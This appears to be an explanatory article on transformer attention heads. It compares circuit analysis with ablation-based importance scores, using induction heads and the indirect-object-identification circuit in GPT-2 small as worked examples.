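# Attention heads in language models: circuit analysis and ablation-based importance compared

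## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that circuit researchers often study, has 144 heads. The on-device model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 1,664. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions without assigning roles to the heads, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each head does.

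Researchers ask two questions about an attention head. The first, which circuit analysis developed to answer, is what the head does, meaning which positions it draws on, what it copies from them, and which later parts of the model use the result. The second is how much worse the model's predictions get without the head, and ablation-based importance scores were developed to measure this. A head's function doesn't always indicate how much the model needs it, and understanding why takes some knowledge of how a transformer produces a prediction.

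### From tokens to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block, made up of heads, and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Only the heads carry information between token positions, because the MLP works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs both take their input from the vectors and add their output to them instead of overwriting them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

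*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". To predict the next word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, "to", by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

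Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers often use the logit difference instead, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

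The logit difference ignores anything that raises or lowers both names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage when the question is how the model chooses between the names, and they recommend KL divergence when the whole output matters. KL divergence compares an altered model's probabilities $q$ with the original's $p$ over all tokens $t$:

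$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 2% and everything else 38%, and an alteration changes these to 30%, 1% and 69%. "Mary" is still thirty times as probable as "John", so the logit difference is unchanged. The KL divergence, treating "everything else" as one outcome, rises from zero to about 0.2.

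### Inside one head

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. What a head adds at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ compresses each $x_j$ into a shorter value vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small, compared with 768 in the residual stream). The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one for each $i$, and set how much each earlier position contributes. The matrix $W_O$ then expands the weighted mixture back to full width. If a head at "to" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and small weights on other positions, its output is mostly $W_O W_V$ applied to the vector at "Mary".

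The weights themselves come from a comparison between positions:

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q x_i$ is the query computed at the position receiving information, $W_K x_j$ is the key computed at a possible source position, and $d_h$ is the dimension of both vectors. A larger dot product between the query and key gives the source a larger weight.

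An attention head has two parts. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there. Each is a pair of matrices inside one head, while the larger circuits discussed below join many heads. Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because only the OV side of each head remains.

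The split also limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because the QK circuit depends on "keep" and the current word, the OV circuit depends on "keep" and the predicted word, and no part of the head depends on all three.

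In deeper models, the vector at "Mary" holds more than the name by the later layers, because earlier heads and MLPs have added to it. The attention pattern alone does not show whether a head that attends to "Mary" is copying the name, its position in the sentence, or something else that an earlier component added.

### Why one head is separable from the rest

The usual description of an attention layer has the heads' results stacked end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the result is exactly a sum. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the layer the same way and give each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$:

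$$\mathrm{Attention}(x)_i=\sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{head}_h(x)_i$$

When every switch is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one switch to 0 removes one head's contribution and leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged, so researchers can describe or remove a single head.

The final residual stream vector at each position is the token's embedding plus the output of every head and MLP at that position. Each component's share of the logits is therefore its output multiplied by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A normalisation step just before $W_U$ rescales the total, and analysts usually hold that scale fixed so that the shares still add up.

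Isolating one head's term in the sum takes some care. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output matrix had already mixed the heads together by then, so the code removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it reported correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

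Newer models complicate the formula, but it still applies to some of them. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, each layer's 32 heads compute their own queries but share two sets of keys and values, so each group of sixteen heads has the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ but different $W_Q$ and $W_O$. The heads' outputs still add. Linear attention departs further from the formula. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe it as folding the preceding text into a running state from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens directly. Their inventory of 59 model releases shows attention designs diversifying, while much of the circuit literature concerns GPT-2 and other models with the plain form of attention.

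Heads within a layer are separable, but later heads depend on those in earlier layers. A later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads, so removing one head changes the input to later ones.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John sentence. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from "John", and some copy the remaining name to the end.

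Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run with a value that carries no relevant information, such as zeros or an average over other texts. On the example sentence, a researcher might replace one head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, then measure how much the logit difference falls.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a specific other input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs on two prompts. The first run uses "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John", and saves one head's output. The second run uses the original sentence as a baseline. The third run uses the original sentence again, with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information that distinguishes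 the two sentences.

Patching gives more control than plain ablation. Zeroing a head removes all the information it carries, perhaps including that the text is English or that a name should come next. Both prompts above share that information, so patching preserves it. However, Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero ablation and mean ablation as special cases of patching.

Once a researcher has altered a head, there are two ways to measure the consequences. The direct effect is the part of the head's influence that goes straight from its output to the final prediction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define it as the change in the output when the head changes and every other component keeps its original value. For a head at "to", its contribution to the logit difference is

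$$(W_U[\text{Mary}]-W_U[\text{John}])\cdot \mathrm{head}(x)_{\text{to}}$$

up to the normalisation scale, where the brackets pick out the vector for each name. Total effect is the whole change when later components recompute in response, and this is what ablation ordinarily measures.

In the example sentence, a head that copies "Mary" to the last position has a direct effect on the prediction. A head that registers the repetition at the second "John" may have a large total effect, but it has no direct effect on this prediction because it writes to that earlier position and a later head must carry its information to the last one.

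For most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a helpful component was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers partly made up the loss. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components repaired roughly 0.3.

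### When function and need come apart

A hypothetical model has a logit difference of 3.0 on the Mary-and-John sentence. Head A attends to "Mary" from the last position and copies the name, contributing 2.0. Head B, in a later layer, can do the same, but it normally contributes nothing because A's output in the residual stream suppresses B's attention to "Mary". Head C, in the first layer, spreads its attention thinly over all the tokens, and its output favours no recognisable group of words. However, the later heads developed during training with C's output as part of their input, and without it their queries and keys no longer match.

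| Removed | Direct contribution before removal | Logit difference after removal | Predictions on other text |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.0 | Normal |
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | Normal |
| B | 0 | 3.0 | Normal |
| A and B | 2.0 | 1.0 | Normal |
| C | 0 | 0 | Ruined |

Head A has a clear function, but removing it doesn't reduce performance because head B compensates. Removing head C severely damages performance, though no one can describe what it does. Ranking the heads by the effect of removal therefore puts C first and A level with B, while an explanation of how the intact model produces "Mary" centres on A and might omit C.

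Real models contain versions of both. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only when the usual heads are missing. The nearest case to C is in Huang's data. Four of the five heads whose removal most hurt the copying task were in the first two layers. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker in a larger rerun. Huang explicitly declines to infer from the damage that these heads perform the copying.

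Both answers are valid. Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if performance without it is comparable, so A is redundant as long as B is present. An engineer who wants a smaller model can delete A, but an explanation of why the intact model produced "Mary" has to include it. C is harder to judge, because "no describable job" may reflect the limits of the available methods of description more than the head itself.

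### Qualitative and quantitative

Calling circuit analysis qualitative and importance scoring quantitative is only roughly right, because circuit studies use measurements to arrive at their named roles and diagrams. Wang and colleagues located their heads with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen connections, and ranked the results by change in logit difference. They then scored the finished circuit on whether it performs as well as the whole model, whether it leaves out anything the model uses, and whether every part of it is necessary. Automated searches rely even less on human judgement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses one that drops a connection whenever the output without it stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original model's, without anyone judging what the connection does.

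Importance scores depend on an analyst's judgment in choosing the texts, the measure of damage and the replacement value, and a large score does not show what the head was computing. Inspecting attention patterns is the most qualitative method. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the field moved away from relying on it after researchers drastically altered attention patterns and got the same predictions. Huang's ordering of causal claims is more useful than the labels "qualitative" and "quantitative". It has five steps: correlation, information that an analyst can decode, an effect of intervention, an effect specific to the task, and a mechanistic role. An ablation score with good controls is evidence for the intervention step. Describing a circuit means claiming a mechanistic role, which requires evidence from the earlier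 steps.

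## Identifying heads by what they attend to and copy

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out the mechanism from the weights. In a much larger study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, many of them from the same group at Anthropic, defined the heads by their behaviour instead, so they could look for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They argued that induction heads might account for most of a language model's ability to use earlier text when predicting later text. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads, so their study allows an early comparison between what a head does and what happens when it is removed.

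### How two heads repeat a sequence

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If the text is repeating itself, the next word is "sat". Researchers write the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is "cat" and B is "sat" in this example.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At the word "sat", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "cat", and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream at "sat". At the second "cat", an induction head in the second layer computes its query from "cat". Its key matrix $W_K$ reads the information the previous-token head added, so the key at "sat" represents "cat". The query and key match, so the head attends to "sat". Its OV circuit then uses the vector at "sat" to raise the logit for "sat". When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the induction head attends to a special token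 at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of an earlier head becomes part of a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and let $P$ be the matrix $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head, which adds roughly $P e_{j-1}$ to the vector at position $j$. The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ then includes the term

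$$(W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K P e_{j-1})$$

The token at position $j$ doesn't appear in this term. The head attends to "sat" only because "cat" came before it, and the identity of "sat" matters only afterwards, in the OV circuit. The term also explains why one-layer models have no induction heads. Without an earlier head, the vector at "sat" has no information about which token preceded it.

To check this account, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices in the term to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the score for one pair of current and preceding tokens. If the head matches identical tokens, the diagonal entries should be large. A second table, for the OV circuit, gives the effect of each attended token on each logit, and copying should also produce a strong diagonal there. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around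 2.5 billion entries, so they summarized the tables by their eigenvalues. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, and a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. All the induction heads in the model were at the extreme positive end for both tables.

A matrix can pass this test by having only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads, so Elhage and colleagues treat the result as evidence that a head copies on average. They had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but they concluded that this didn't make the check circular, because strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads compose with which. The previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads turned out to rely also on a head that attends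 to the last several tokens.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, another interpretability group, described a more direct test in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers took two-layer models and replaced a head's attention scores with the scores implied by the description of what the head does. They compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore falls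 outside its usual description, even in a two-layer model.

Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head at the second "cat" attends to the first "cat" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This mechanism uses Q-composition and requires position information in the residual stream, which the models in their own study didn't have. Seeing a head repeat sequences therefore doesn't establish which mechanism it uses.

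### A behavioural definition

Analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came just after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

In a random sequence, no token is a more natural continuation than any other, so the head can only rely on the earlier occurrence. In ordinary text, it might instead attend to "sat" because "sat" is a plausible word after "cat".

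Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write out a formula for the prefix-matching score, which they call the induction score. They give the model a sequence of $N$ tokens twice in a row and average the attention from each token in the second copy to the token it should be attending to in the first:

$$I=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

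Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With $N=4$, the sequence is A B C D A B C D, and the sum covers positions 5, 6 and 7. The head should attend from position 5, the second A, to the B at position 2, and from positions 6 and 7 to positions 3 and 4 respectively. If these three weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is $2.4/3=0.8$. A head that attended evenly to every position so far would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 and score 0.17. Bajaj and colleagues use $N=1000$, which lowers the score for even attention to about 0.0007. A head that attended only from each repeated letter to its first occurrence would score zero.

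Olsson and colleagues use a similar score, which they compute on 25 random tokens repeated four times and average over ten such sequences. To measure copying, they multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix, subtract the average logit, and keep only the logits the head raises. The copying score depends on how much of that increase goes to the attended token, and ranges from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's logit.

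Both scores are continuous, and no fixed threshold separates induction heads from other heads, although Olsson and colleagues found a clear group scoring far above chance. In small attention-only models, the scores correlated well with measures based on the weights. But models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying. Olsson and colleagues call these "anti-copying" heads and don't count them as induction heads. A score based only on attention, like the one in the formula above, can't distinguish them from induction heads.

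Other researchers can easily apply the behavioural definition to other models. Tom Lieberum used it to find likely induction heads in two public model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Most were in the middle layers or later, whereas in Anthropic's own 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network.

### When in-context learning appears

In-context learning often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues use a broader definition, under which it is any improvement in prediction as the model gets further into a text. They measure it as

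$$\text{in-context learning score}=L_{500}-L_{50}$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on the $k$th token of a text. The score is negative when the model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, though they usually give only its size. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average.

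They studied 34 models. Most were small, with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with only attention. Six were what they call full-scale models, with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They saved each small model 200 times during training and each full-scale model 14 or 15 times. For each saved version, they computed the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching scores of its heads.

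In-context learning appeared abruptly in models with more than one layer. It was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed at that level. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads or developed much in-context learning. The transition, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change, also appears as a small bump in the overall training loss.

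They also looked at predictions of individual words in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the phase change, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

The timing is still only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset. They say that no scheduled change in the training settings explains the transition. However, they place it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

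Surprisingly, the score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and the score compares only later positions. A constant score can therefore hide changes in how a model uses context. As training continues, the loss at token 50 falls, and a 0.4-nat improvement from that lower loss is probably harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute to the improvement by then. They consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

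To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In a "smeared key" model, each head's key at a position is a mixture of the usual key and the key from the position before:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a value of $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The key at "sat" can now include information about "cat" without an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump, and it did. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than usual.

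The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers intervened and the result changed as predicted. It doesn't completely isolate induction heads, since smeared keys give every head information about the preceding token, which other mechanisms could use. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, but caution that larger models may have other mechanisms.

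### Ablation with frozen attention patterns

Ablation provides the strongest evidence in the study. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from the small models, at many points in training, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. Each ablation took two runs, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment with frozen attention patterns, but Olsson and colleagues also set one head's output to zero in the second run.

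The other heads' attention therefore stayed the same as in the intact model. Removing a head could change the information that later heads moved, but not where they moved it from. The result is between a direct effect and a total effect. In a model without MLPs, this procedure is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that includes the removed head's output.

Freezing the patterns affects which heads appear important. A previous-token head contributes mainly by determining where the induction head attends. The second run keeps that contribution in place, so the procedure doesn't measure it, even though the induction head couldn't work without it. Freezing also prevents one kind of compensation. In the hypothetical model in the previous section, removing head A did no damage because head B began attending to "Mary". If B's attention pattern were frozen, removing A would lower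 the logit difference by the full 2.0. Freezing therefore brings the ablation result closer to what a description of the intact model would suggest.

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which measures how much lower the loss is at token 500 than at token 50. Suppose removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 4.0 to 4.3 and at token 500 from 3.6 to 3.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but the gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues explain that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so the context contributes more when the general knowledge is damaged. A head can therefore be important to the model and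 still appear unhelpful on this score.

They also compared the effect of removing each head with the effect of the phase change. For each of 10,000 tokens, they recorded how much the loss changed during the phase change and how much it changed when they removed the head. For induction heads, the two changes tended to have opposite signs, so removing an induction head partly reversed the phase change.

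For two heads, the behavioural score would have given the wrong prediction about what ablation does. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that wasn't an induction head also resembled a reversal of the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained.

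The results in small models with MLPs were broadly similar, but Olsson and colleagues are more cautious about them. Without MLPs, in-context learning is close to a sum of contributions from separate heads, so removing one head removes one part of the sum. In a model with MLPs, removing a head might disrupt an MLP simply by shifting its usual input, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP might also depend on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one would do little damage.

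Heads can mask each other's importance even in attention-only models. If two heads do similar things and one is ablated, the normalisation before the unembedding can rescale what remains, so each head looks less important than it is. This masking is separate from self-repair, in which later components respond to the loss of an earlier one.

Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much computation. They estimate that the total computation grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, because larger models have more heads and each ablation takes more computation. Testing a model ten times larger would therefore take about 21 times as much.

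### Induction heads that do more than repeat

Most text doesn't repeat itself word for word, so literal repetition couldn't explain most in-context learning in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore propose that some induction heads also work with approximate matches. If A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B, such a head could complete [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B]. In a translation, for example, A\* and B\* might be consecutive English words, and A and B their French equivalents.

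They looked for examples in their 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters and described three heads in detail. They classified all three as induction heads based on the tests with random tokens.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on a prompt containing the same sentence in English, French and German. From each word, the head attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word in the translation, adjusting for differences in word order. It didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and they suspect that later layers process its output further. Its copying score was only 0.20, which makes it the least convincing of the three as an induction head, since the definition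 requires copying as well as prefix matching.

The pattern-matching head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue lizard: 2". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, so there are four categories. To predict the number, the head attended from the colon to earlier lines in the same category. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category.

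Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways that one head could do all this. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English would be copying. Alternatively, the head may always perform the same matching, and the result may depend on what earlier layers supply. If those layers represent a French word and its English equivalent similarly, a head that matches similar vectors will also match translations.

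These examples make it plausible that induction heads in large models contribute to more than repetition. They don't show how much, because the researchers selected the heads as illustrations and didn't remove them to see whether translation or categorisation got worse. The examples also show that a head's scores on random tokens give little indication of what else it does on real text, so the label "induction head" gives limited information about it.

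### How strong the evidence is

The study also makes two arguments that rely more on reasoning than on new experiments. One is based on how induction heads work. They use earlier text as a set of examples, and a longer text contains more examples, so they should help more as a text goes on. This supports the claim that they contribute to in-context learning, but doesn't show how much. The argument is a little stronger for two-layer attention-only models, where the only obvious alternative is a head that copies tokens without matching what came before them. One-layer models also have such heads but don't develop much in-context learning.

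The other argument is that small and large models look alike on every measure that Olsson and colleagues could apply to both. Models of all sizes with more than one layer form induction heads, show the same abrupt improvement, and reach about the same in-context learning score. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect some of these measurements to differ.

Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that they account for most of it:

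| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" grade for the majority claim in large models seems generous. The evidence is mostly about timing, and with only 14 or 15 saved versions of each large model, two changes can appear simultaneous when they aren't. The resemblance between small and large models is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because models that clearly differ in ability have nearly the same in-context learning score.

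Olsson and colleagues also describe how the correlation could be misleading. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then form at the same time as other mechanisms that need two or more heads, and some of the improvement in in-context learning could come from those. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have many more heads and therefore more room for such mechanisms. The smeared-key experiment doesn't rule it out, because it covered only one-layer and two-layer models. Ablations in large models would be a better test, and later researchers have run some. Bajaj and colleagues tested list recall in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that removing high-scoring heads generally harmed it more than removing random ones.

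## Tracing a circuit of heads by hand

While Olsson and colleagues looked for one type of head in many models, Wang and colleagues started with one behaviour of one model, GPT-2 small, and traced it back through the heads until they could explain how the words of a sentence lead to the prediction. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the resulting circuit the most studied in any language model.

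The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, the right answer, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, using 100 first names and both orders of the two names. GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and the right name's probability averages 49%.

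A simple rule solves the task: find the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads in their circuit, which they sort into seven classes, implement this rule. Head 9.6 in the table is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came before |
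| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
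| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The total of 26 heads depends partly on a cutoff. Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight backup heads somewhat arbitrarily, keeping those with an effect above 2%. Their abstract on the ICLR website gives 28 heads instead.

### Path patching

Tracing a circuit requires measuring single connections, such as whether head 8.6 affects the prediction by changing what head 9.9 attends to. A head's total effect combines all its connections, so Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure them separately. Path patching tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. It also needs a second version of the sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to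 the store, Emma gave a drink to", which has no right answer because no name repeats.

1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its stored output from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its stored output from the original sentence, but let the MLPs and normalisation layers recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
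4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head. If the logit difference falls in step 4, the intact model was using the connection between sender and receiver to get the answer. Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. When the receiver is the final residual stream, they call the result the sending head's direct effect. Their measure includes changes that pass through MLPs, which the definition by McGrath and colleagues excludes.

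Path patching is an ablation limited to chosen paths, because it replaces a head's output with its output on the three-name sentence, which lacks the information needed for the task. An importance score and a circuit diagram can therefore both come from replacing a head's output and measuring the change in the logits.

### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the end of the model. They took each head in turn as the sender at the last word, "to", with the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

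The drop shows that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favour "Mary", but not how. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. In a sample of 500, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues removed the effect of attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and applied the head's OV circuit to it, as if the head were attending only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score is the percentage of names that pass. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, and Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. The copy score is the best evidence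 for that label because it tests what the weights do with names in general and can be compared with the scores of other heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the sign of their output reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong. Later researchers linked them to a broader behaviour called copy suppression. Their function is about as clear as that of the name movers, but ranking heads by how much their removal harms performance on this task would put them at the bottom, because the model does better without them.

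### What directs the name movers

The name movers can copy any name, so something has to make them attend to "Mary" instead of "John". It probably acts through their queries, because the model computes the key at "Mary" before any name has repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, and found four heads that mattered: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

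At the token "to", these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the intact model, the four heads must therefore reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads.

S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones in the same pattern preserves the position but not the name. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause preserves the name but reverses the position. The table gives the logit difference after each type of patch.

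| Name signal | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals approximately add:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

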